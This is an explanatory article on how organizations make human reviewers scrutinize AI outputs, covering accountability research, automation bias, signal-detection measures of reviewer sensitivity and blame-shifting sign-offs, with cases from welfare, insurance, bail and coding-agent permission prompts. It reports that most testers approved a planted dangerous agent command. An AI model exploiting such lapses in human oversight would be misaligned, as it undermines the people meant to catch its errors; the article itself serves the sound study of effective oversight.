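# Designing accountability so that human reviewers scrutinize AI decisions

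## Human review of AI decisions and what counts as scrutiny

Human review of AI decisions is the practice of having a person, the reviewer, approve, change or reject an AI system's output, either before or after it takes effect. The sign-off is the recorded act by which the reviewer approves an output and becomes answerable for it. Organizations usually justify human review by saying that AI systems make mistakes and people can catch them. People often can, but a sign-off looks the same whether the reviewer read the case closely or clicked through it, and an organization may want the sign-off mainly so that it knows whom to blame. Psychologists have studied for decades how people's judgment changes when they expect to answer for it, and their findings bear directly on how to get reviewers to scrutinize AI outputs.

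### Three reviewers

A benefits officer opens a claim that software has flagged as likely fraud. The officer has the claimant's file, a risk score and a button to refuse payment. If the officer relies on the score alone, an honest claimant may go without money because of a pattern in other people's claims.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does not tell staff when a model has flagged the case they are reviewing. New claimants of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, can ask for an advance on their first payment, and DWP paid 1.4 million advances in the year to March 2025. A machine learning model selects the riskiest requests, and a member of staff decides each one. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the reviewer sees no risk rating and is not told that the model selected the case, and DWP mixes in control cases that the model did not select. The reviewer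 therefore has no recommendation to agree with and must decide from the file.

Suppose a health insurer's software compares a treatment request with the policy's rules and drafts a denial, which a doctor on the insurer's staff must sign. The doctor can open the patient's records or move to the next draft with one click. Signing takes a few seconds, while disagreeing means opening the records, forming a view and writing it down. The doctor also seldom hears what happened to the patient.

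The newest case is that of the engineer using Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's machine. In manual mode, it asks permission before acting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these permission prompts. Users are evidently able to say no, since they reject 39 percent of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval.

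The 97 percent approval rate proves little on its own, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have taken less care than usual, but even with a generous allowance for that, most of them were not reading the prompts.

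### Accountability, responsibility, liability and blame

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgments to someone who can reward or punish. According to *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015), a review of the psychological and management research, the person must believe that an audience that matters to them might evaluate the decision and ask for an explanation, and that the result could have good or bad consequences for them. Researchers in this tradition treat accountability as a state of mind because it depends on the person thinking an evaluation could happen, even if none ever does. If the insurer's rulebook allows the medical director to audit denials, but no doctor there has ever heard of an audit, the doctors are formally accountable but probably behave as if they were not.

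Responsibility means having the task. The denial is the doctor's responsibility from the moment it enters the queue, even if nobody ever asks about it. Some researchers use "responsibility" and "accountability" interchangeably, as Hall and colleagues note, but those who separate them say accountability adds an outside audience.

Liability determines who faces legal consequences, such as paying damages or losing a licence. It can fall on the insurer rather than the doctor. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for large language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) complain that the literature treats accountability as interchangeable with liability, transparency and explainability. They describe liability without accountability as "punishment without proof".

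Other people assign blame after a decision, whether or not the decision-maker expected it. An officer who never expected a question about a refused claim may still take the whole blame once a newspaper finds the claimant. That unexpected blame cannot have made the officer read the file more carefully. An officer who did expect it was accountable at the time, and that expectation could have changed the decision. An organization can therefore use a sign-off to move blame onto a reviewer without adding any check.

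### Scrutiny and rubber-stamping

Almost everyone who writes about AI in high-stakes settings calls for human oversight, but Chaturvedi and colleagues found that authors commonly don't state who reviews the AI's decisions, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, considers oversight effective when the human's involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm.

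Influencing outcomes is a sensible goal for human review, but it is a poor test of an individual reviewer. If the software makes no mistakes for a week, a careful officer changes no outcomes that week but has still done the job. It seems better to define scrutiny by how the reviewer would respond to a mistake. Scrutiny is review in which the reviewer weighs evidence beyond the AI's own answer and reaches a result that depends on whether the AI is right. Rubber-stamping is approval that the reviewer would have given whether or not the AI was right.

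Scrutiny requires a reviewer both to weigh the evidence and to let her answer depend on it. A doctor might read every page of a patient's records and still talk herself into the drafted denial each time. She has weighed the evidence, but her reading doesn't protect patients because it never changes her answer. Nobody can identify a rubber stamp from a single approved case, since careful and careless reviewers both approve when the AI is right. Their decisions differ only when the AI is wrong, and in most workplaces those cases are rare and nobody has labelled them.

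### Why counting overrides does not measure scrutiny

An override is a reviewer's decision to change or reject the AI's output. Organizations can easily count overrides, but the count is an incomplete measure of scrutiny because it doesn't show which cases the reviewer overrode. A total of zero is still a reason to suspect that a reviewer isn't scrutinizing the output.

If an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong, a reviewer who overrides 50 decisions at random will correct about 2.5 errors, because 5 percent of the decisions are wrong. The other 47.5 overrides will make correct decisions wrong. Together with the 47.5 errors the reviewer missed, that leaves about 95 wrong decisions. A second reviewer also overrides 50 decisions, but looks at the evidence first and catches 30 of the AI's errors. This reviewer misses 20 errors and makes 20 correct decisions wrong, which leaves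 40 wrong decisions.

| Reviewer | Overrides | AI errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Overrides at random | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Overrides after checking | 50 | 30 | 20 | 40 |

The random reviewer and the checking reviewer both override 5 percent of the AI's decisions, but the random reviewer leaves more than twice as many wrong decisions. The organization would have done better if the random reviewer had approved everything.

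Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with how people tell a real signal from noise, has standard tools for this. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI. The method starts from two proportions. The hit rate, $H$, is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer overrides. The false-alarm rate, $F$, is the share of the AI's correct answers that the reviewer overrides. From these come two numbers, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for the closely related task of correcting AI-assisted work:

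$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.05)$ is about −1.64. The first number, $d'$, is sensitivity, and the second, $c$, is the criterion, which measures response bias. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes sensitivity as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the reviewer, and the criterion as where the reviewer draws the line between them. A reviewer with a high $c$ wants a lot of evidence of a problem before overriding, while one with a negative $c$ leans towards rejecting.

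The random reviewer has a hit rate of 5 percent (2.5 of 50) and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent (47.5 of 950). Sensitivity is therefore zero, meaning this reviewer does not distinguish flawed outputs from sound ones. The checking reviewer has a hit rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of about 2.1 percent, which gives a sensitivity of about 2.3. Scrutiny as defined above requires a sensitivity greater than zero, and an override rate cannot show that a reviewer meets this requirement.

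Nor is there one correct override rate for a given reviewer, because the best place for the line depends on what each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives the rule for that. If one folds the benefits of getting a case right into the costs of getting it wrong, the rule is that the reviewer should override when the evidence is at least $\beta^*$ times as likely to turn up with a wrong output as with a right one, where

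$$\beta^* = \frac{\text{share of outputs that are right}}{\text{share that are wrong}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a needless override}}{\text{cost of a missed error}}$$

If a missed error and a needless override are equally harmful, $\beta^*$ is 950 divided by 50, or 19, and the reviewer should demand strong evidence before overriding. Under the theory's usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width, a reviewer as sensitive as the checking reviewer would do best by overriding about 29 cases in 1,000, which would leave about 35 wrong decisions instead of 40. If a missed error is 19 times as harmful as a needless override, as it might be when the output is a command that deletes a company's database, $\beta^*$ falls to 1. An equally sensitive reviewer should then override about 164 cases, catching about 44 of the 50 errors but also overturning about 120 correct answers.

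If one team overrides 3 percent of AI decisions and another overrides 16 percent, a manager can't tell from those rates alone which team is checking the decisions. Setting a quota for overrides may well make things worse, since reviewers can meet it by changing their threshold for overriding or by picking cases at random, and neither makes them better at spotting errors.

Accuracy scores can also hide a change in how much evidence people require before making a judgment. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people in Britain judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked unaided. Others saw a recommendation from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, which the experimenters had calibrated to be right 70 percent of the time, and some of these also got explanations or tools for exploring alternatives. Another group could explore the evidence with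 the AI's help but saw no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity, which measures how well people tell the cases apart, differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they would say that the theme was present (their criterion, $c$, was lower by 0.19 to 0.34, against a baseline of about 1.16), while people who explored the evidence without one stayed close to the unaided group. Participants who knew more about the task told the cases apart better, but their criterion was no more stable.

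The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, and the criterion here concerns their answers to the puzzles, not their decisions to overrule the AI. Still, the experiment shows that a recommendation can change which mistakes people make without changing how many they make. In fraud work, reviewers could accuse more honest claimants and miss fewer fraudsters while the score on the manager's dashboard stays the same.

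The Claude Code figures also lack the data needed to make this distinction. Anthropic reports that testers caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions wore on, but not how often they refused harmless ones. If they refused fewer of both, they had mostly become more willing to approve commands, and a warning about the stakes might help. If they refused fewer dangerous commands only, they had become worse at telling the two apart, and a warning would probably do little.

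All these calculations require knowing which outputs were wrong, and often nobody knows. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of software that selects candidates for job interviews. The provider might define a fair result as a minimum selection rate for minority groups, but it is unclear whether the employer's reviewer must accept that definition or may apply another. Without an agreed right answer, nobody can calculate a hit rate. Some agencies use the reviewer's own decision as the right answer. DWP, for example, counts a referral by its model as correct when the member of staff then refuses payment. This is defensible because staff do not see the model's rating. If they saw it and simply followed it, every referral would count as correct. Another way to get a known answer is to plant errors in the reviewer's work, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command.

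### Automation bias

Reviewers may miss errors because they are tired, rushed or badly informed, or because they lack the authority to act. But reviewers with time, good information and full authority also miss them, a problem usually called automation bias. This is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for information and weighing it oneself. It produces two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when a benefits officer approves a fraudulent claim that carries no flag. A commission error is following a wrong automated recommendation despite available evidence against it, as when a doctor signs a recommended denial that the patient's records contradict. Omission errors are especially hard to spot in an organization's statistics because the system made no recommendation for the reviewer to override.

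*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment from the 1990s that measured both. Eighty undergraduates flew a simple simulated aircraft on a desktop computer, using a joystick to keep a marker lined up with a moving target. At the same time, they had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials of a little more than eight minutes each.

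Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, a display that announced events and gave instructions. It was nothing like a modern AI system, and the experimenters had built failures into it. They told these students that the aid was not completely reliable and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (about 41 percent), while students who faced the same events without ever receiving prompts missed 0.18 (3 percent). On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Only one student never did so, and 23 percent did so every time. These commission errors have no comparison group, because students without the aid had no instructions to follow. The 3.92 therefore measures how common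 the mistake was, but not how many wrong buttons the students would have pressed anyway.

The aid improved overall performance because it helped on the many occasions when it worked. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those who did not. An organization that looked only at total performance would have been right to keep the aid, but its reviewers would have done worse when the aid failed, which is when their scrutiny is supposed to matter.

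The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they guessed that it gave correct notice of events about 81 percent of the time, when the actual figure was 94 percent.

Professional pilots did no better in related trials than the undergraduates, who were working for course credit and may have had little reason to care. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reports that virtually all the pilots in a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco shut down an engine when the alerting system falsely indicated a fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire that they could check. When asked afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

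More recent work suggests that the size of the effect depends on what the machine recommends. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with each of its five answers already labelled correct or incorrect, together with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2, so the proposed mark was always wrong. Half the teachers were told that a colleague had proposed the mark, and half that an algorithm had. When the mark was too harsh, the gap between the teachers' grades and the fair grade was an estimated 0.30 points, or 22 percent, larger if they had been told it came from an algorithm. When the mark was too generous, its stated source made no significant difference.

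Even when the harsh mark was attributed to a colleague, teachers who saw it gave final grades that were an average of 1.39 points from the fair grade, although they had the evidence for the right answer. Much of the effect therefore comes from seeing any proposed answer, and only the extra 0.30 points relate to automation. This is not reassuring for the insurance doctor, because a drafted denial is a harsh recommendation from a machine.

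Both experiments hint at why people defer. After the flights, Skitka asked the students with the aid whether it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints. Among these 39 students, those who agreed more strongly had made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. In the Greek experiment, the ability and responsibility that teachers ascribed to the algorithm statistically accounted for more than half of the extra deference to harsh marks. If people check less because they feel the machine has taken over the duty to check, making them answerable for the result is an obvious remedy to try. But the evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best, because the students and teachers answered these questions after the task, and some may have credited the machine with responsibility to explain an error they had already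 made.

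## How a signature can move blame without adding a check

Managers who require a sign-off usually expect it to make the reviewer careful. They seldom spell out why it should, but the argument has four steps:

1. Signing an output makes a person answerable for it.
2. A person who is answerable expects to pay for errors.
3. A person who expects to pay for errors checks the output.
4. Checking finds the errors.

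All four claims have to hold. If one fails, the organization still knows who approved an output, but the approval is no reason to believe the output is right. The claims about checking need separate evidence, from experiments that vary how accountable people are and from cases where even a diligent reviewer could not have found the error. The claims about answerability and expected punishment concern what the signer believes about blame, and neither is safe to assume.

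### Whom signers hold accountable

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the stated author of a document changes how managers review it. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 813 of whom completed a review task and passed an attention check. In the task, each manager had 20 minutes to mark the errors planted in five documents (job descriptions for the HR managers, budgets for the finance managers).

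Managers in the same field all received the same documents. The researchers told one group of managers that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. They told another group that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who reported to the manager and appeared on the department's organizational chart. The remaining managers read that a human employee named Alex had written them. All the managers had to review the drafts and sign off on them, so if signing alone determined who was accountable, the label should not have mattered.

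Across the whole sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on how well managers found errors, how often they asked for another reviewer when asking could leave them worse off, or how much accountability they accepted.

The effects appeared only among managers whose firms already list AI agents on organizational charts, who made up 23 percent of those surveyed. Heil (2026) gives the figures in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a commentary on the latest version of the paper. Among these managers, those who thought they were reviewing an AI employee's work caught 17 percent fewer errors than those who thought they were reviewing a tool's work. Their rate of requests for additional review was 22 percentage points higher, against a baseline of 50 percent. Out of 100 points of accountability, they assigned about 9 fewer to themselves and about 8 more to the AI.

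The figure for errors varies between versions. The March 2026 draft gives 16 percent, which is the fall in a combined score that rewards managers for catching errors and penalizes them for flagging things that were fine. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarizes a magazine article by members of the research team, gives 18 percent and doesn't mention that the result comes from a subgroup. Its readers would conclude that the label affects managers in general, which the experiment did not find.

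The March draft also has the underlying levels, which are worth seeing next to the changes:

| Outcome | All managers, "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | Firms with AI on the chart, "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | 41% | about 0 | 37% | −7 points |
| Asked for more review at a possible cost | 46% | +2 points (not significant) | 50% | +22 points |
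| Accountability assigned to self | 59 of 100 | −1 to −2 (not significant) | 51 of 100 | −9 |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | 14 of 100 | +3 (not significant at 5%) | 19 of 100 | +8 |

Even with the "AI tool" label, managers assigned themselves only 59 of the 100 points and divided the rest among their team, their leaders and the software. They also missed more than half the errors, so their checking was already weak, and the label weakened it somewhat further.

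There are good reasons to be careful with the subgroup result. If 23 percent of the final sample came from firms with AI on the chart, that is about 190 people, or roughly 60 per label. The difference between these managers and the rest was significant at the 5 percent level for review quality and at the 1 percent level for requests for more review, but only at the 10 percent level for accountability. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the experiment's public registration, lists no organizational-chart subgroup among its planned analyses, and Heil notes that this was not the primary split the team had registered. The researchers randomized the label but not whether a firm had AI on its chart. Firms that list AI agents are larger on average, and their managers in the sample were more junior. The researchers found no similar pattern when they split the sample by firm size, industry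 or daily AI use, which makes those explanations less likely, but something else about these firms could still explain the result.

The extra requests for review are ambiguous too. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* quotes Wiles's interpretation that these managers think "it's already not my job" and pass the work along. But the experiment rewarded managers for judging their own performance accurately. Those who asked for another reviewer gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Most managers in this group caught well under half, so asking was usually the better choice. The March draft also reports that the "AI employee" label made these managers' requests match their actual performance more often. In a real firm, the next reviewer might have found the errors they missed, but the experiment didn't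 test this because it ended before any second review. Adding a second reviewer also creates problems of its own.

The shift in accountability is harder to defend, because an AI system can't be penalized. Wiles and colleagues interviewed a manager who said of a mistake by the AI, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that staff at another organization have named their agent Kevin and ask why Kevin made a mistake. If the signer thinks Kevin is answerable but the organization can only discipline the signer, the organization can use the signature to assign blame to someone who didn't realize they were accountable.

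The Greek teachers in the experiment by Goulas and colleagues also had the final say over grades, yet they deferred more to harsh marks when the marks were labelled as an algorithm's. The effect was strongest among younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology, the kind of teachers a school might well choose to supervise a grading system.

In the same experiment, teachers on average rated the algorithm less favourably than the human colleague, whether the proposed mark was harsh or generous. That is hard to reconcile with the explanation that they saw the algorithm as able and responsible, so it is unclear whether they handed over responsibility or deferred for some other reason. The marks also went to no real student, and no head teacher would ask the teachers to explain them. The experiment is good evidence that having the final say doesn't make people correct an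 error, but much weaker evidence about people who expect to defend their decision.

### Why agreeing with the AI can be the safer choice

Suppose the insurance doctor does feel answerable for every denial she signs. Whether this makes her look for errors depends on which errors she expects to be blamed for. If she overrides the software and is wrong, the mistake is hers alone, but if she follows it and is wrong, she can point out that the company's own system recommended the denial.

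Let $f$ be what she expects to pay for a wrong decision made by following the AI, and $o$ what she expects to pay for a wrong decision made by overriding it. If she thinks the AI is wrong with probability $p$, overriding costs her less than following only when

$$p > \frac{o}{o+f}$$

If a reviewer faces the same penalty for wrongly overriding the AI as for wrongly agreeing with it, she should override whenever she thinks the AI is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty is 100 for a wrong override and 20 for a wrong agreement, she should override only when she is more than 83 percent sure the AI is wrong. A doctor who is 70 percent sure that a patient deserves treatment would then protect herself by signing the AI's denial.

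The same asymmetry also weakens the doctor's incentive to check. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases and a thorough check would always reveal the error. If the penalty for agreeing with a wrong decision is 100, checking reduces her expected penalty by 5, so she will put up to that much effort into it. If the penalty is 20, checking reduces her expected penalty by only 1. She is still answerable and still expects to be punished for some errors, but her incentive to check is one-fifth as large. The incentive depends on how much checking changes the expected punishment, so a reviewer who expects the same blame whether or not she checks has no selfish reason to check, however severe the blame is.

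Bail decisions in Kentucky offer some evidence that professionals respond to this kind of protection. A bail judge decides on what terms a defendant can go free before trial. Everyone can see the mistake if the judge is lenient and the police arrest the defendant again, but nobody finds out if the judge jails someone who would have behaved well. The state has used algorithms to score defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. It later added explicit recommendations for only some cases.

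Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate two explanations for why judges follow algorithms. If judges follow them for better predictions, the new recommendations should have changed nothing, because judges already had the predictions. If judges follow them because they are less liable for a mistake when they follow a recommendation and more liable when they depart from it, lenient bail should have become more common in the lower-risk cases that the lenient recommendations newly covered. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, which supports the second explanation.

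Albright describes the results as consistent with reduced liability, and they don't support a much stronger claim. A judge might also read an official recommendation as a statement of what the state wants, or use it to save time. The study is evidence that a recommendation can change a professional's decision without adding any new information about the case, and the liability explanation fits that well. It isn't evidence that recommendations make judges worse, because the judges may have been right to become more lenient. Their earlier caution could have come from fear of blame.

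Judges do not always follow the software's recommendations, though. A brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia (American Constitution Society, 2018) found that risk tools had little effect on incarceration rates, even though they recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants. It also found that judges varied tremendously in how closely they followed the recommendations. A recommendation can still have a large effect on marginal cases while leaving the overall rate about the same. But the brief suggests that judges don't always take the cover from blame that a recommendation offers. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they used the scores strategically to manage competing pressures from their institutions. Such judges may rely on a score when it protects them from blame and ignore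 it otherwise.

The blame a reviewer risks by disagreeing with an AI is easier to measure in medical malpractice cases, because researchers can ask people to act as jurors. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues did this in an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025. More than 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer and whose patient then sued. The researchers varied whether an AI had also examined the scan and what it had found.

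In the brain-bleed case, about 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, 50 percent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73 percent when the AI had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. The lung-cancer case had the same pattern, with 65, 64 and 79 percent.

These results support only half of the worry about shared blame. Making the same mistake as the AI gave the radiologist no clear protection, since the differences from the no-AI cases were too small to distinguish from chance. Overriding an AI that turned out to be right carried a clear penalty. The participants' judgment here is defensible, because a radiologist who dismisses a warning has had one more chance to find the bleed than one who never received a warning. But a radiologist who studied the scan closely and one who barely glanced at it would both face the penalty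 if they dismissed a correct warning.

The experiment's comparison also leaves out patients harmed by an unnecessary scan or biopsy after a radiologist accepts a false alarm. These patients are less likely to sue, so a radiologist who cared only about lawsuits would be better off accepting every flag the AI raises. Doing so would reduce missed cancers but increase false alarms, and it would require no scrutiny.

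### What the organization gains

A reviewer who does not check may still be useful to the organization as someone to blame. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the name "moral crumple zone" to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash. Her main cases were the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the control systems that had confused them.

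A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how blame can be divided. One of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. US accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had made a real mistake, as reviewers who take the blame usually have. That makes it easy for everyone else to stop asking why the system depended on the reviewer never making one.

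Observers may do this even when they have nothing to gain. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, who study how people work with automation, have proposed a way to calculate a person's share of responsibility for an outcome. In its simplest form, the measure is

$$R = \frac{H(Z \mid A)}{H(Z)}$$

where $Z$ is the final decision, $A$ is the automated system's output, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The numerator is how uncertain the final decision remains once one knows the AI's output. For a reviewer who approves everything, nothing remains uncertain, so $R$ is zero. The measure captures influence and not skill. If an AI's yes and no answers are equally common, a reviewer who overrides 5 percent of them at random has an $R$ of about 0.29, although those overrides mostly do harm.

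In a laboratory experiment published in *Human Factors*, Douer and Meyer had one person make decisions with the help of an automated system while another person watched. Each pair worked with two systems of different ability. The decision makers behaved roughly as the theory predicted, relying more on the better system. But the observers made too little allowance for the system's ability when they judged how responsible the decision makers were. A manager who makes the same mistake will blame a reviewer for following an AI that the reviewer was right to trust.

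Reviewers who know that observers overrate their role should expect to be blamed for errors, but this supports the argument for sign-off only if checking helps them catch those errors. If the AI is far better than the reviewer at the task, checking will seldom reveal the error, and the reviewer will be blamed anyway. The reviewer can then do little except refuse the job or build a record of having followed the procedure. Heil reports that Wiles and colleagues make a related point about managers, whose requests for an additional review leave a record that they did not sign off alone.

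It is also unclear how much a company gains from having a reviewer who can take the blame. Employers often have to pay for their employees' negligence, so a signature may not protect the company from a lawsuit. The signature is more useful for telling a regulator or a newspaper that a qualified person made the decision. A company that wants it mainly for this purpose has little reason to pay for the time and information the reviewer would need to check the decision.

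The usual advice to companies is to name a human owner for every AI agent. Wiles and colleagues agree, but add that firms should set minimum standards for review. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) objects that naming one owner may push the blame onto the nearest employee, who signed off on a system they did not design and had little power to stop. It cites interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management who had to explain and defend decisions that AI systems had made. Naming an owner solves the problem that Wiles and colleagues found, in which the signer thinks the AI is answerable, but it doesn't give the owner time to review. When the owner has no time, it may be fairer to hold the organization answerable instead.

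### 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each

In March 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica described sign-off on a very large scale at the American health insurer Cigna, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna's software, PxDx, checked the diagnosis on a claim against a list of those for which the company would pay for the test or procedure. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches.

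Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the internal records that ProPublica obtained. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. The denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or full-time work for about 75 doctors over the same two months.

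Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine procedures and automatically approved claims with the right diagnosis codes. It later added that the software was a simple sorting tool that used no artificial intelligence, and that the review took place after treatment, so a denial did not stop anyone from receiving care.

This reply is partly right. The 300,000 figure counts only denials, so it doesn't measure how many claims the software paid promptly. An average of 1.2 seconds is also less damning if every claim in a batch has the same mismatch, because a doctor could consider the rule once and apply it to all of them. But if anything in a patient's records could justify the test, the doctor had to open the records to find it, and nobody can do that in 1.2 seconds. The denials came after treatment, but that doesn't help patients much,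 since they may then owe the bill.

These sign-offs were rubber stamps, as defined here, wherever the patient's records could have changed the answer. The doctors were formally answerable because their names were on the denials, but they had little reason to expect that anyone would bring an error back to them. ProPublica reported that when Cigna considered adding one test to the system, the company estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal. If patients with wrongful denials had appealed at that rate, 19 out of 20 errors would never have come to light.

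State regulators told ProPublica that they expected a doctor to make the decision when a claim was denied on medical grounds, and the signatures turned a sorting tool's output into a doctor's decision. But the signatures did not protect Cigna once the public learned how the doctors had made those decisions. When customers in California sued over the denials in July 2023, they sued Cigna and not the doctors who had signed.

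## Whether answerable people check automated advice more carefully

Cigna's doctors had little reason to expect questions about their denials, so that case can't show whether expecting questions would have made them open the records. Experimenters can test this by telling a randomly chosen group that they will have to justify their work, then comparing how many of the machine's mistakes that group and the others let through. This is the most direct test of the third claim in the argument for sign-off, that a person who expects to face consequences for errors checks the output.

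Few experiments have tested accountability among people working with automation. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies. Later researchers have mostly used written reminders or small payments. These are easier to arrange than an interview, but usually nobody questions the participants.

### Answering for accuracy and answering for speed

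Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 2000. Students worked on a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed, and the experimenters varied what the students were accountable for. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. They also did more to verify the aid's recommendations, according to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023).

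Students held accountable for other goals, such as speed, did not improve in the same way. That makes sense if accountability leads people to work harder at whatever they expect to be asked about. Checking a gauge takes time, so a student who has to defend her speed has a reason not to check. Similarly, if the insurer's medical director asks only how many cases each doctor closed in an hour, the doctors are accountable for speed, which gives them a reason not to read the records.

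The result may not be as good in an office. In this group's flight tasks, the evidence against a wrong instruction was on the same screen, so participants could check it at a glance. The benefits officer has to read a file, which may not show whether the advice is wrong.

Wilkins raises another problem, which is that a researcher acting as an authority figure was present in the earlier experiments. Most reviewers work without one. He therefore had 40 people play a computer simulation without an authority figure present, in which they could share resources with an automated partner. He told half of them that an interview would follow and the other half that he was not collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in both their own and the automated partner's scores.

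This suggests that an announced interview can affect behaviour when nobody is watching, but the comparison favours finding an effect. People who hear that nobody is recording their results may try less hard than usual, which could explain the difference even if the other group took no extra care. Wilkins also measured eleven outcomes, found differences in three, and calls the results inconclusive.

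In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), Shah and Bliss had 52 undergraduates identify targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students the experimenters had made accountable.

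If the groups were equal in size, each combination of aid and accountability had only 13 students. The difference alone also doesn't show what the accountable students did differently. They may have checked the aid's answers against the picture, or they may have noticed that the aid was poor and stopped using it. Ignoring an aid that is wrong 40 percent of the time is sensible, but it isn't scrutiny, because the students would have ignored its right answers too.

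### Imposed and felt accountability

Professional pilots responded differently from the students. In an experiment that Mosier and her colleagues published in 1998, pilots flew simulated flights in highly automated cockpits, where they could make both omission and commission errors. Making some of the pilots accountable made no significant difference to their performance.

Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked it against other cues more often and made fewer errors than the other pilots.

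The first comparison concerns imposed accountability, which is what an experimenter or employer sets up. The second concerns felt accountability, which is what the person believes. Accountability is by definition an expectation in someone's mind, which suggests that the felt kind is what matters. The pilots' results may therefore show accountability working, but a correlation of this sort would also appear if feeling accountable had no effect.

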